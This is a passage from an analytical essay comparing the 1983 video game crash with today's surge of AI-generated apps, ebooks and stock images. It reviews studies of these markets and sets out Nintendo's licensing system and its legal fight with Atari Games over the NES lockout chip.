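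On Gellene's figures, most of the fall came after 1983, when there was much less to buy. In July 1984, Warner sold Atari's console and computer businesses to Jack Tramiel, the founder of the computer company Commodore, who stopped developing games and laid off most of the people who made them. Mattel sold its games division, and most of the small publishers had closed. The $100 million for 1985 therefore doesn't measure how much American families would have spent if shops had kept offering new games.

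### The competing explanations

Bad games were the most common explanation at the time. Tannenbaum wrote that poor and look-alike products had disappointed customers, and Gellene wrote that many people blamed these products for the collapse. The Strong National Museum of Play's *What Video Game Crash* similarly argues that, for every good independent publisher such as Activision, many others rushed out badly designed games, although it describes 1983 as a wonderful year to be a player. Rawson Stovall, an 11-year-old who wrote a newspaper column on video games, told TIME, "My friends are confused and disappointed by all of the stuff out there."

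Smith accepts that bad games may have shaken buyers' confidence a little. But he thinks the market would have crashed even if every game had been brilliant, because the industry had made twice as many cartridges as people could afford. His evidence comes partly from interviews with Atari's sales, marketing and finance staff, whom earlier writers had rarely asked. People in those jobs may remember the crash as a logistics problem, just as players remember the games, but reports from 1982 and 1983 also describe the orders, returns and inventories they recall.

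Home computers also competed with consoles. A price war pushed some models below $200 in 1983, and people could use them for both games and schoolwork. Atari's console, which had once cost $150, fell to as little as $59.95. Commodore sold perhaps three million Commodore 64s that year, according to another article by Farquhar. Competition from computers helps explain why people stopped buying consoles, but not why a shop would sell *Robot Tank* at half price to someone who already owned a console. Home computer sales also slumped in mid-1984, so not all of the money that left consoles can have stayed in computer games.

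Michael Katz, an Atari executive, told Gellene that the market had been saturated. By the time of the crash, about a third of American households had a video game machine, which left fewer new customers. According to industry estimates from 1988, new owners bought four to six games in their first year, and experienced players bought three to five a year. At the midpoints of these ranges, an owner's purchases fall by about a fifth after the first year. If people had kept playing, saturation would have slowed the growth in cartridge sales, and perhaps slightly reversed it, but it couldn't have eliminated 95 per cent of sales.

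Something must therefore have led people to stop playing or buying. The Christian Science Monitor attributed this to boredom, and the arcades offer some support for that explanation. Players could judge a new arcade machine for 25 cents, and arcades had no glut of surplus cartridges. Yet at least 2,000 of the country's 10,000 arcades closed in 1983, and profits fell by 85 per cent at Bally, the leading maker of arcade machines. However, the number of arcades had more than doubled in the previous two years, so an excess of arcades may explain many of the closures.

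Stilphen blames Atari's management for most of what went wrong, including Kassar's treatment of the programmers who became competitors and his reliance on a console designed in the 1970s. Several of these decisions made the glut worse. Atari could probably have absorbed more unsold stock than it did, but Kassar had a background in marketing and believed the company could rely on its name. Still, bad management at one company doesn't explain why about 30 others each expected to sell a million cartridges.

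Gallagher and Park (2002), in *Innovation and competition in standard-based industries*, analyse the console business in terms of switching costs, the number of existing console owners, and complementary goods (here, games). A console is worth little without a supply of new games, which in turn are worth little without console owners. This dependence helps explain how a bad year became a collapse. As publishers failed, people had fewer reasons to buy a console, and as fewer people bought consoles, the remaining publishers lost customers too.

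The crash was also largely limited to North America, which makes a general loss of interest in games a less likely explanation. Nintendo released its Famicom console in Japan in July 1983, and 19 per cent of Japanese homes owned one by 1986. *Wherever Hardware, There'll be Games* (Jörnmark, Axelsson and Ernkvist, 2005) reports that the crash affected Japanese companies less, while most American ones left the market. In Europe, where people mostly played on home computers, the crash had little effect. Companies there did not have Atari's distributors or its pile of returned cartridges.

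### Did buyers stop trusting games?

Prices fell for good and bad games alike, publishers of good games lost money, and total spending eventually collapsed. These facts fit the lemons problem, but clearance sales would have had the same effects, so telling the two explanations apart requires other evidence.

The number of games sold is probably the best such evidence. If distrust had pushed prices down, shops should have sold fewer games. They sold about a third more in 1983, as would be expected if supply had grown faster than demand. Farquhar remembers his friends owning more games after *E.T.* because games had become so cheap. He doesn't recall anyone deciding to stop buying, although he thinks they became less eager for the next big title. He was a child and is describing one group of friends, but his account is consistent with TIME's estimate.

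The contents of the bargain bins also matter. Ardan sold *Space Invaders*, *Missile Command* and *River Raid* for $7.97 each, and these were among the best-liked games for the console. A customer who knew exactly how good every game was might still have bought three of them instead of one new release at $25 or $30. New games could therefore lose sales to the bins without any hidden quality. Nor did Ardan charge one price for everything, as a shop would if buyers could see no difference between games. *Ms. Pac-Man*, a much better game than Atari's *Pac-Man*, cost three times as much as *E.T.*

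Buyers also still paid full price for some new titles. The toy company Parker Brothers sold its version of *Q\*bert* for $28 to $40 in 1983, and it reached first place on *Billboard*'s video game chart within two months. Players already knew the game from the arcades, so they risked little by buying it. An unknown game from a new publisher would have been harder to sell. Hidden quality probably did matter there, because a parent who couldn't tell a careful game from a careless one had no reason to pay $30 more for it. Distrust may also have grown in 1984, but there are fewer figures for that year.

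The surplus of cartridges explains the fall in prices better than distrust does, and it probably did more harm because buyers couldn't judge a game's quality before buying it. Surplus and distrust are hard to separate, as Atari's *Pac-Man* shows. The game sold extremely well although critics disliked it, and according to the *New York Times* report that Farquhar summarises, its success convinced Atari that it could sell almost anything. People who had paid $40 for it may have hesitated to buy *E.T.*, but by then Atari had ordered millions of copies.

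### Unsold cartridges and unsold listings

An online game store today resembles the market of 1982 in some ways. Newcomers can enter easily, many of them copy the latest hit, and shoppers find it hard to judge games from unknown companies. New games also compete with discounted old ones, as *Robot Tank* did with *Space Invaders*. This competition may be stronger now because old digital games don't go out of stock.

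Digital stores have no unsold stock. A publisher in 1982 had to pay for a million cartridges before it knew whether anyone wanted them, and shops had to pay for their share. When the games didn't sell, both needed cash quickly and had to accept whatever price they could get. As Smith points out, publishers of digital games don't have to guess the size of the first shipment. A digital game that nobody buys leaves no copies for a closeout dealer to sell off when the publisher goes bankrupt, so even ten thousand unpopular games in a store don't force anyone to cut the price of the good ones.

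Shops in 1983 also had limited shelves. Once cartridges had lost them money, they had good reason to give the space to other products, which shut out good games along with bad ones. The owner of a digital store gains little by abandoning games, because an extra listing takes up almost no room. The comparison with 1983 is therefore weakest as a way to predict a sudden collapse, which is what people most often use it for. Too many listings are more likely to cause congestion, which can hurt unknown developers for years while the store's total sales keep growing.

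Heavy losses ended the flood of 1983, at least among publishers. Quaker Oats gave up after only a year without a hit. The leftover cartridges took much longer to disappear, and Farquhar saw a friend buy a boxed copy of Atari's *Yars' Revenge* for 99 cents in 1990 or 1991, but every sale reduced the pile. A digital listing stays up no matter how many copies it sells. Someone who generates a game for a few dollars loses only that much when it fails, and may make another. Because the losses are so small, generated games are less likely than Atari's cartridges to bring down the companies that sell them, but their makers also have less reason to stop.

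## What generated content has done to books, apps and images so far

In September 2025, the software developer Mike Judge published an essay called *Where's the Shovelware?* AI companies were claiming that their tools made programmers several times faster. Judge reasoned that if this were true, people would be releasing low-quality software in bulk, and public counts would show it. He charted new mobile apps, Steam games, web domains and projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. He found no surge in any of them and concluded that the tools didn't work nearly as well as advertised.

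Within a year, App Store counts had made Judge's account out of date, because most of the surge in new apps came after he wrote. According to TechSpot's *Apple's App Store is being inundated with low-quality vibecoded apps*, Sensor Tower estimates that the number of new apps fell to a low of about 420,000 a year, then grew by 30 per cent in 2025 to reach 600,000. Another 560,000 appeared in the first half of 2026, twice as many as a year earlier. These figures imply about 280,000 new apps in the first half of 2025, perhaps a fifth above the 2024 rate, an increase that is easy to mistake for ordinary variation.

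Another analytics firm, Appfigures, counted 60 per cent more app releases in the first quarter of 2026 than in the same quarter of 2025. MacStories' *Coding Agents Are Reshaping the App Store* (2026) recommends taking the firm's reports with "a large grain of salt" but accepts this one, and links the growth to Anthropic's release of the model Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025.

Judge also asked how much faster programmers had become. A count of apps can't measure that, because the same total could come from experienced developers working faster or from newcomers making their first app.

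### How much extra code becomes a product

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers as they started using AI coding tools between 2022 and 2025. It combined public records of their work with confidential usage data from Microsoft, which owns GitHub. The study covered three kinds of tool: autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types; interactive agents, which edit and run code while the programmer watches; and autonomous agents, which take on a whole task and return finished changes.

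Programmers tend to try a new tool when they are starting a busy project, so a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate the tool's effect. Demirer and colleagues therefore matched each adopter with a developer who had been about as active over the previous 12 weeks and was also submitting work on the matching date. They took the comparison developer's record from one year earlier, because by 2025 an active programmer might have been using AI privately. As a check, they ran the same comparison for two products without AI, GitHub's paid plan and the packaging tool Docker, and found much smaller effects.

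The gains shrank at every step from writing code to publishing software. In the table, a commit is a saved bundle of changes, a pull request is a request for colleagues to review and accept changes, and a release is a packaged version for users.

| Stage | Rise with autocomplete, measured | Rise with autocomplete, by the formula below | Rise with all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | (starting point) | about 1,630% |
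| Files changed | 51% | 54% | about 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 30% | about 180% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 19% | about 150% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 13% | about 50% |
| Releases | 10% | 9% | about 30% |

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with fresh human effort. If one stage's output grows by a factor *G* and the human effort stays the same, the next stage grows by

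*G*′ = (θ*G*^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

θ measures how much a stage depends on the material coming in, and σ measures how easily material can replace human effort. The values that best fit the autocomplete results are 0.75 for θ and 0.25 for σ, so ρ is −3. A σ this low means extra code is of little use without extra people to review and assemble it. With these values, multiplying the lines of code by 3.28 raises releases by 9.1 per cent, and an unlimited supply of code would raise them by only 9.5 per cent.

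Demirer and colleagues treat this calibration as suggestive, since it fits two numbers to five data points. Agents do better than the formula predicts because they also help with later stages. The estimate for releases is the least certain in the table. It covers only developers who had published releases before adopting a tool, and among the interactive agents it depends mostly on Claude Code, whose users released 29 per cent more. The effect was close to zero for GitHub's own agent and OpenAI's Codex.

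These results mean that code now takes almost no effort to produce with AI, but finished software still does, at least for people who test and review their work. Makers of shovelware can skip testing and review. The study would mostly miss them because it excluded people with no earlier activity on GitHub, as well as tools such as Replit and Lovable, which are used mainly by non-programmers. A 30 per cent rise in releases among established developers couldn't by itself double the number of new apps. Newcomers probably account for much of the surge, though nobody has counted them.

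### Apps that few people try

Demirer and colleagues also collected monthly records from four software marketplaces. New iPhone apps numbered between 30,000 and 50,000 a month from 2023 to early 2025 and reached about 100,000 in April 2026, close to Sensor Tower's average for that half-year. New titles in the Chrome Web Store, which offers browser extensions, rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000, but the growth began in 2024, before the agents arrived. New apps on Google Play fell from more than 120,000 a month in mid-2020 to 42,000 in January 2025, then recovered to about 60,000. There was no acceleration on SourceForge, an older site for desktop software.

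To find out whether anyone used the additional apps, the paper added up the attention that each month's new apps received in their first three months, measured by ratings on the iPhone and by downloads on Android and Chrome. If the extra apps had found users, these totals would have grown. Between 2024 and 2025 they stayed roughly level on the iPhone and Android, and on Chrome they continued an earlier decline. The paper's introduction extends this finding to all four marketplaces, but there are no usage figures for SourceForge.

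A larger share of new apps also failed to reach a small audience. The share of iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79 to 86 per cent, and the share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18 to 31 per cent. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the new apps didn't help people find software that suited them better either.

The figures don't fully support that conclusion, because the number of apps reaching ten ratings may have risen even as the share fell. At the start of 2025, at most 50,000 new iPhone apps came out each month and 21 per cent of them reached ten ratings, which is at most 10,500 apps. If 14 per cent of the 100,000 apps released in April 2026 did so, that would be 14,000. Ratings are also a poor measure of small, useful apps. A teacher who makes a vocabulary app for a class of 25 may never get ten ratings and may still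 be happy with it.

The flat totals rule out a wave of new blockbusters up to early 2026, but they don't show why the extra apps went unused. Demirer and colleagues suggest that the apps are poor or that people don't find them, and say their data can't separate the two explanations. A store could test this by showing a random selection of new apps to many more people. If hardly anyone kept them, poor quality would be the likelier cause. If many people did, the problem would be that users weren't finding the apps.

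### Ebooks and the detector

Ebooks offer more direct evidence, because researchers can run a book's text through software that detects machine writing. Reimers and Waldfogel have changed their estimates considerably since they first published their study in January 2026. They had no detector at that point, so they compared books released before and after AI arrived, and calculated that AI could eventually raise the surplus readers get from books by a quarter to a half.

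In May, Reimers and Waldfogel added a detector and asked the narrower question of how much the books it flagged had added to each year's new releases. The answer for 2025 was 7 per cent. In the latest version, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (2026), they call the gain modest and replace "Quality" in the title with "Usage", which fits the data better because their main measure is a count of ratings.

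Most of the detailed figures come from the May version. Amazon offers no complete list of its ebooks, so Reimers and Waldfogel sampled its search pages, taking 160 random titles for each category and month from 2020 to 2025. This gave them about 331,000 of some ten million books. They then ran 1,000-word previews of 48,193 of these through Pangram's AI detector, and counted a book as AI unless the detector judged the whole preview human-written.

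Monthly ebook releases on Amazon were fairly stable until mid-2022. *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market*, a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, puts them at about 120,000 in late 2022 and 300,000 by late 2025. An AI-text detector found almost no AI text in books from before 2023 but flagged 53 per cent of those released in 2025. The release counts support that result. Amazon added about 1.29 million ebooks in 2022 and 3.08 million in 2025, so if AI caused all of the growth, it would account for 58 per cent of the 2025 books. AI books also seem to have added to the others rather than replaced them, since the number without detected AI text rose slightly, to about 1.45 million.

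Book releases grew most in non-fiction. Between the busiest month of 2022 and the busiest month of 2025, releases grew ninefold in travel, sevenfold in sports and fivefold in self-help, but by less than half in literature and fiction. Shoppers can't easily judge many of the fastest-growing kinds of book before buying them; a traveller, for example, finds out whether a guidebook is right only after arriving.

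The AI books drew 61 per cent fewer ratings than other books of the same category and month, and their average score was about 0.2 stars lower. Ratings are a fair stand-in for sales, with a correlation of about 0.6 seven months after publication. But Reimers and Waldfogel also project every book's ratings forward to its sixth year, from the rate at which books of each age gain ratings. The oldest AI books in their data had been on sale for little more than three years, so it isn't known whether generated books will keep selling as older books did.

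About 1.6 million AI books raised the value of 2025's new releases by 7 per cent, or by 3 to 10 per cent under other assumptions about how readily readers swap one book for another. The surplus formula counts every extra book as a gain, so only the size of the gain is informative, and it is small. It would be smaller still if measured against all the books readers can buy, including those published in earlier years.

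AI books may do badly because AI writes badly or because weaker authors use it. To separate the two explanations, Reimers and Waldfogel collected all 479,650 ebooks released since 2008 in eight small categories, such as women sleuths and alternative history, and checked 9,120 recent ones for AI text. More than 40 per cent of the books by authors who began after 2022 contained AI text, against about 10 per cent of those by established authors. Among established authors, the least successful used it most. In 2025, AI books had 78 per cent fewer ratings than other books. Between books by the same author, the gap was only 29 per cent.

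Most of the difference therefore comes from who uses AI, but the tools also seem to make a given author's books less appealing. This second effect was 35 per cent in 2023 and may be shrinking as the tools improve, though the estimates are too imprecise to be sure. A ban on AI text would remove many books that readers ignore, but their authors weren't attracting many readers before they used AI.

### Are human authors losing money?

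Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues studied a narrower market with better sales data. They sampled 14,419 self-published novels, mostly romance, fantasy and crime, published between January 2023 and March 2026. One of the five largest publishers gave them daily sales figures, and they ran the full text of each novel through the Pangram detector. Novels with substantial AI text made up 20 per cent of the sample but only 12.1 per cent of copies sold and 11.3 per cent of revenue. Among the best-selling 5 per cent of novels, they made up 10 per cent.

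But their share of sales has grown from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. Readers spent $1.7 million on eight AI-heavy titles under one pen name, and the best-selling single book sold 80,431 copies. Others look more like shovelware. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a *New York Times* report about a romance author known as Coral Hart, who released more than 200 novels under 21 pen names in a year. The novels sold roughly 50,000 copies in total, or about 250 each.

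Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that the supply of books is growing faster than spending on them. They report that between the first quarter of 2023 and early 2026, the catalogue grew 38.3-fold, while the number of titles with sales in a quarter grew 19.2-fold and quarterly revenue only 8.9-fold. The catalogue figure overstates the surge in releases because it is a running total that starts from zero in January 2023. If authors had released 1,000 novels every quarter, the total would still have grown 13-fold, from 1,000 at the end of March 2023 to 13,000 three years later. Dividing 38.3 by 13 gives the average quarter about three times as many releases as the first, which is still a large rise and similar to the one Reimers and Waldfogel found.

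The comparison between titles and revenue has the same flaw. Every book in the sample was new at the start, and new books sell best. Suppose that each novel earns $800 in its first quarter and then half as much each quarter as in the one before, and that the same number of novels comes out every quarter. After 13 quarters, 13 times as many titles are selling but revenue has only doubled. Revenue per selling title has dropped by 85 per cent, even though no author is earning less than before.

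Chakrabarty and colleagues also made a fairer comparison, counting only what each book earned from advance orders and its first 90 days on sale. By this measure, revenue per selling title fell between the 2023 and 2025 releases in six of eight genre groups. Among books with no AI text, it fell in seven of eight, a decline that low-earning AI books can't have caused just by lowering the average. The exception was fantasy, supernatural and horror novels, where AI text arrived latest and revenue per human-written title rose by 35 per cent. Chakrabarty and colleagues see this as evidence against a general slump.

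It's plausible that AI books took some of these authors' sales, but the evidence is weak. One genre group went the other way, which could reflect a change in readers' tastes. Earnings for all types of book rose in 2024, while AI text was spreading, and then fell in 2025. The study has no sales data from before 2023, so it's impossible to tell from it whether earnings per title were already declining.

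The study is hard to reconcile with Reimers and Waldfogel's finding that the number of human-written books and their typical usage stayed steady, but the two teams looked at different books and measured different things.

| | Reimers and Waldfogel | Chakrabarty and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Books | Amazon ebooks of all kinds, 2020–2025 | Self-published genre fiction, January 2023–March 2026 |
| Titles that barely sell | Included | Left out |
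| Text checked for AI | 1,000-word preview | Whole book |
| Measure of success | Ratings, projected to six years | Sales and revenue in the launch period |
| AI books | 53% of 2025 releases | 20% of the sample |
| Books without AI text | Number and usage stable | Revenue per title down in seven of eight genre groups |

Both findings could be true. If a novelist earns a fifth less from each book but keeps publishing, sales records would show a loss while a count of releases would show no change. Reimers and Waldfogel also found that authors who were active before AI have released more books since 2024, possibly in part to make up for lower earnings. According to the latest version of their paper, these authors' output of books without AI text has held steady, so the increase seems to have come from books made with AI.

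Reimers and Waldfogel have the better data on whether authors have stopped writing, because they can compare the years before and after 2022, and they found no sign that authors have stopped. Chakrabarty and colleagues have the better data on earnings because they have actual sales figures, but they can't show what those earnings would have been without AI. Neither study adds up what individual authors earned from all their books in a year, which would show how much AI has harmed them.

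### Stock images

Human creators have cut back more clearly in the market for stock images, the ready-made photographs and illustrations that companies license for websites and brochures. Goldberg and Lam (2025) studied one large marketplace using difference-in-differences. This method takes the change in the part of a market that a new technology has reached and subtracts the change in a part it hasn't, which removes trends common to both. They found that many new sellers entered with AI images, and that both the images on offer and those people bought became more varied and better. Output of images made without AI fell as AI images replaced them.

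Part of that fall may have been a protest. Reimers and Waldfogel cite research by Peukert and colleagues, who found that stock-image creators produced less after learning that AI companies were training on their work. They also cite Kim, Jin and Lee, who found that established artists in the anime and manga style produced less after text-to-image tools appeared. Image creators have cut back in more than one market, unlike book authors.

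AI displaced human image-makers faster than human novelists, perhaps because image buyers and novel readers want different things. A designer who needs a picture of two people shaking hands can see the whole product before paying and rarely cares who made it, so an adequate generated picture can immediately replace a human-made one. Novel readers often follow particular authors, and they have to spend hours on a book before they know whether they like it. On this account, the photographers' losses come mostly from ordinary competition, since buyers can see what they are getting and, on Goldberg and Lam's evidence, are getting better images.

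### Which of the three forces appear

Making more works has brought the clearest gains in images and small gains in books, but it had produced no visible gain in apps by early 2026. The lack of hit apps is the more surprising result, because if nobody can predict which apps people will like, thousands of additional attempts should have produced a few successes. Either the additional apps are much worse on average than the old ones, or users haven't found the good ones.

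Congestion fits the app figures well. Releases doubled in the first half of 2026 while downloads grew by only 2 per cent, as Mendes reported, and a growing share of new apps reaches almost nobody. But congestion does harm only if people are missing apps they would have liked, and nobody has yet shown that they are. The fall in launch earnings for human-written novels could also come from congestion, or from readers choosing cheaper books they enjoy just as much.

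Ebooks show little sign of the lemons problem, in which distrust drives good sellers out. The number of human-written ebooks hasn't fallen, and buyers don't treat all ebooks as equally risky. In Reimers and Waldfogel's sample, AI books cost $7.94 on average and the others $16.46, although differences between categories explain part of the gap. Buyers often can't tell how a book was made, and sometimes its publisher can't either. In 2026, Hachette cancelled the horror novel *Shy Girl* after an outside analysis found that AI had written most of it. Most readers, however, seem to manage without knowing, and they ignore most AI books, probably because they choose by reviews, rankings and familiar names.

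No market in these studies has collapsed as video game sales did after 1982. App downloads are still rising slowly, established authors are publishing more, and buyers of stock images have a wider choice. The worst documented losses fall on people who make images without AI and perhaps on self-published novelists, though their former buyers have mostly stayed in the market. The app evidence is the most likely to change, because the steepest part of the surge came in 2026 and the comparisons of early usage mostly cover apps from 2024 and 2025.

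## How Nintendo closed its platform after the crash

In 1985, two years after unsold Atari cartridges filled American shops, Nintendo began testing the same market with a new console, the Nintendo Entertainment System (NES). Unlike Atari's console, the NES rejected every cartridge that Nintendo hadn't made, so other companies had to sign a licence to sell games for it.

Howard Lincoln, a senior vice-president at Nintendo's American subsidiary, called this "the only way we could assure that there would be consistent, quality software". *Atari Games v. Nintendo* (Lunney, 1989), a law-journal article by a Stanford law student, quotes him and reports that home video game sales in the United States recovered from $100 million in 1985 to about $2.3 billion in 1988, of which Nintendo had 74 per cent. But the licence also limited how many games publishers released, where they sold them and when they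 paid, so the recovery doesn't show that quality control caused it.

### The licence, step by step

Lunney lists the main NES licence terms, which Nintendo admitted in court papers. The best public example of the detailed wording is FindLaw's *License Agreement for Game Boy, Game Boy Color and Game Boy Pocket* (2015), a copy of a contract Nintendo signed around 2000 with the publisher Bay Area Multimedia. It covers a handheld console and dates from more than a decade after the first NES licences, so it is a guide to how Nintendo worked rather than proof of each NES clause.

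A publisher first needed Nintendo's programming specifications and tools. The Game Boy contract required the publisher to keep them secret and to get Nintendo's approval for any outside contractor who saw them. The publisher also promised not to decompile Nintendo's code, x-ray its chips or strip them with chemicals.

The publisher then developed the game at its own expense and sent Nintendo a prototype with the instructions and all the on-screen text. Nintendo checked that the game ran without errors, met its content guidelines and had a rating milder than Adults Only from an independent ratings board. Games for the colour model also had to make good use of colour, and the publisher had to show this before the game was half finished. The contract had no requirement that a game be fun to play. If Nintendo rejected a game, it had to explain why, and the publisher could correct the game and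 resubmit it.

Nintendo let each NES publisher release only a few games a year, though accounts differ on whether the limit was two, four or five. The best evidence is Rader's (1992) appeals court opinion in *Atari Games Corp. v. Nintendo of America Inc.*, which gives the limit as five new NES games a year for every licensee. Nintendo and a former licensee were fighting over these terms, so both had reason to correct a mistake. The opinion describes the licence that Atari Games signed in December 1987, and Nintendo may have set a different limit before then. At five games each, the 36 licensees Lunney counts could have released at most 180 new games a year, whereas more than 300 appeared for Atari's console in the second half of 1982.

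Nintendo's licence barred publishers from licensing a game for any other home console for two years after it first went on sale. It also barred them from selling their cartridges outside the United States.

Once Nintendo had approved a game, it made the cartridges and sold them to the publisher, who sold them to shops. According to GamesRadar's *The Top 7... Nintendo mistakes*, an NES publisher had to order at least 10,000 cartridges. The Game Boy contract also sets minimum orders, though the public copy leaves out the numbers. With each order, the publisher had to provide an irrevocable letter of credit (a bank's promise to pay that the publisher couldn't withdraw) for the full price. Nintendo could change the price, which included its royalty, without notice. The publisher also paid for shipping from Japan.

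If a cartridge cost the publisher $12, the minimum order of 10,000 would have cost $120,000 before any copies reached a shop, and the publisher owed that money even if nobody bought the game. Generating the game for free would have saved the programmers' wages, but the publisher would still have risked the $120,000.

Finally, the publisher had to sell the game under Nintendo's trademark and put Nintendo's quality seal on the box.

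### The lock and the key

Nintendo enforced these terms with a program called 10NES, which ran on two chips: a "lock" chip in the console and a "key" chip in every cartridge Nintendo made. When a player inserted a cartridge, the chips exchanged a timed sequence of signals, and each checked what it received against the expected sequence. If the signals matched, the game ran. According to the retro-computing blog Nicole Express, the lock chip reset the console about once a second if the signals stopped or differed, making the game unplayable.

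To keep the program secret, Nintendo burned it into the chips in a form that people couldn't easily read. Mailland's *How Nintendo Bled Atari Games to Death* explains that the need for secrecy was another reason Nintendo made every cartridge itself. The publisher delivered its code, and Nintendo added the key and returned finished cartridges. A publisher therefore couldn't make extra copies on its own, and Nintendo had the final say on how many cartridges of each title existed.

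Some companies sold games without a licence by bypassing the lock chip. Camerica's *Micro Machines* cartridge sent a spike of negative voltage into the chip when the console started, which disabled it long enough to prevent the resets. Nintendo added diodes to later consoles to block an earlier version of this method, used by Color Dreams. Despite the unlicensed games, Nintendo kept most of the market.

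### What the seal told buyers

Nintendo's seal was a certificate from someone other than the seller, for a product that buyers couldn't judge in the shop. It showed that Nintendo had tested the game and made the cartridge. But every licensed game carried the seal, so it couldn't help buyers choose between them.

Nintendo also promised very little with the seal. The Game Boy contract licenses the "Official Nintendo Seal of Quality" trademark, but makes the publisher solely responsible for the game's quality and states that Nintendo's approval creates no warranty. The publisher had to give buyers a warranty of at least 90 days and repair cartridges for three years. In 2003, Nintendo dropped the words "of Quality" from the seal.

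Nintendo's seal was not a reliable guide to a game's quality. LJN's *The Uncanny X-Men* and Bandai's *Dr. Jekyll and Mr. Hyde* both carried it, and players still list them among the worst games for the console. Some good games didn't have it. Nicole Express praises an unlicensed version of the arcade game *After Burner* that Sunsoft, a Nintendo licensee in Japan, programmed for Tengen, a label owned by Atari Games. Tengen also sold *Pac-Man* with a licence and the seal, and a few months later sold practically the same game without either.

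Publishers also got around the annual cap by using second labels, each with its own allowance of titles. Konami released additional games in America as Ultra Games, and Acclaim acquired another label when it bought LJN in 1990. Nintendo manufactured the cartridges and must have known who was behind them, so it evidently made exceptions for publishers it wanted to keep, and the cap worked better against unknown companies than against successful ones.

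Lunney thought the seal should have been optional. If buyers valued Nintendo's approval, they would pay more for games that had it, and publishers would ask for it without being forced to. Nintendo could reply that a buyer who brought home a terrible unapproved game might blame the console and stop buying games altogether, which would hurt everyone who sold them. Lunney answered that Nintendo should tell the public which games it had approved. That might have protected buyers, but an optional seal couldn't have stopped companies from making too many cartridges.

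### Which restriction prevented another glut

Atari had let distributors return unsold cartridges for credit, but Nintendo's publishers couldn't return theirs to Nintendo. Publishers paid for cartridges in advance, so they had a strong reason to order only what they expected to sell, and Nintendo could cut their orders further. If a publisher still misjudged demand, Nintendo's money was not at risk.

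Requiring payment in advance and controlling quantities therefore addressed the surplus of cartridges, the main cause of the crash, more directly than the seal did. The cap probably helped too. Lunney argues that a publisher limited to five games a year will release the ones it thinks are strongest, so Nintendo doesn't need to judge them. This works only as well as publishers can predict what players will like. Where they can't, a cap also keeps out some surprise hits.

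The chip made the other restrictions enforceable, since without it publishers could have ignored the licence, as Activision had done with Atari. But a lock wasn't always necessary. Nintendo sold the console in Japan as the Famicom, and the first version had no lock-out chip. Licensing was much less strict, according to Nicole Express, and licensees could still make their own cartridges. More than a thousand games came out for the Famicom, compared with roughly 700 for the NES in North America. Japanese players complained about bad games too, but the market kept growing.

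The comparison is imperfect because American shops, unlike Japanese ones, had recently lost money on unsold games, so a console that nobody else could flood may have been easier to sell to them. Nintendo itself also made many of the most popular games in both countries. Still, Japan shows that bad games alone don't bring down a console market when the good ones still sell and publishers can cover their losses.

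### What the closed system cost buyers

Nintendo could also earn money on each cartridge, which gave it another reason to control them. Lunney illustrates this with invented figures. A console costs $100 to make, and eight million people buy one at that price. Each $50 increase loses a million customers. The table compares what happens if Nintendo charges no more than cost, adds its profit to the console, or adds $20 to each cartridge.

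| Nintendo's pricing | Buyers' gain beyond what they pay | Nintendo's extra profit | Value lost because people don't buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything at cost | $1.6 billion | none | none |
| Console at $300 | $400 million | $800 million | $400 million |
| Console at cost, $20 added to each cartridge | $76 million | $1.52 billion | $4 million |

The last row assumes that players buy games in exact proportion to how much they value the system. Someone who would pay $40 above cost buys two cartridges, and someone who would pay $400 above cost buys 20. Lunney calls this almost certainly wrong, since some people love just a few games. But the closer it is to true, the more Nintendo earns and the less its customers gain. The console's low starting price also lets more families try it. On these figures, the lock would be worth having even if it did nothing for quality.

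Lunney worried most about the cap and the exclusivity clause working together. Only a few very popular games come out each year, and a publisher limited to five games will give Nintendo its best ones. Owners of rival consoles then can't play those games for two years. Fewer people buy the rival consoles as a result, which gives the next publisher even more reason to choose Nintendo. Lunney compares this to a telephone network, which people join because everyone else is already on it. He would have let Nintendo keep its closed system but not the exclusivity clause, since a publisher could convert a game for another console at little cost if the licence allowed it.

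### Tengen's copied key

Atari Games, the former Atari arcade division that Warner kept when it sold the home console business in 1984, began studying the NES lock in 1986. Its engineers monitored the signals passing between the chips, then peeled the chips layer by layer and examined them under a microscope, but they couldn't reconstruct the lock's program. In December 1987, the company gave up and took a licence from Nintendo.

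Early in 1988, a lawyer for Atari Games asked the US Copyright Office for its copy of the 10NES code, falsely claiming that Nintendo was suing the company and that it needed the code for its defence. Atari Games' engineers used the copy to correct their own transcription and wrote a program called Rabbit, which sent the console the signals it required. Rabbit ran on a faster chip than 10NES, so the engineers had to add pauses.

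In December 1988, Atari Games began selling its own NES cartridges under the Tengen name and sued Nintendo for $100 million, accusing it of monopolising the market (Los Angeles Times, *Claims Japanese Rival Monopolizes Market*, 1988). Nintendo countersued. In March 1991, a federal judge ordered Tengen to stop selling the games and recall those it had shipped to shops (Los Angeles Times, *Nintendo Wins Court Order Halting Rivals*). Atari Games appealed.

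The appeals court upheld the order in September 1992. Rader wrote that Nintendo couldn't own the idea of unlocking a console with a stream of signals, but it could own the arbitrary set of instructions that produced this particular stream, because programmers could have written many others to do the same job. Rabbit produced signals indistinguishable from Nintendo's, even though its instructions differed line by line.

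The ruling gave locks only limited protection. The court also held that copying a program temporarily to learn how it works can be fair use, which would have allowed a competitor that obtained the code honestly to build its own key. Atari Games couldn't use this defence because it had lied to get the code. In a similar case about Sega's Genesis console, another appeals court ruled in favour of the publisher Accolade. Console makers got stronger legal protection only in 1998, when the Digital Millennium Copyright Act generally banned bypassing cryptographic locks.

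Nintendo and Atari Games settled out of court in 1994, so the case never reached a final ruling on whether the licence itself broke antitrust law. Atari Games had earlier failed to get a court order against Nintendo's licensing practices, and it dropped its appeal on that point.

### The 1991 price-fixing settlement

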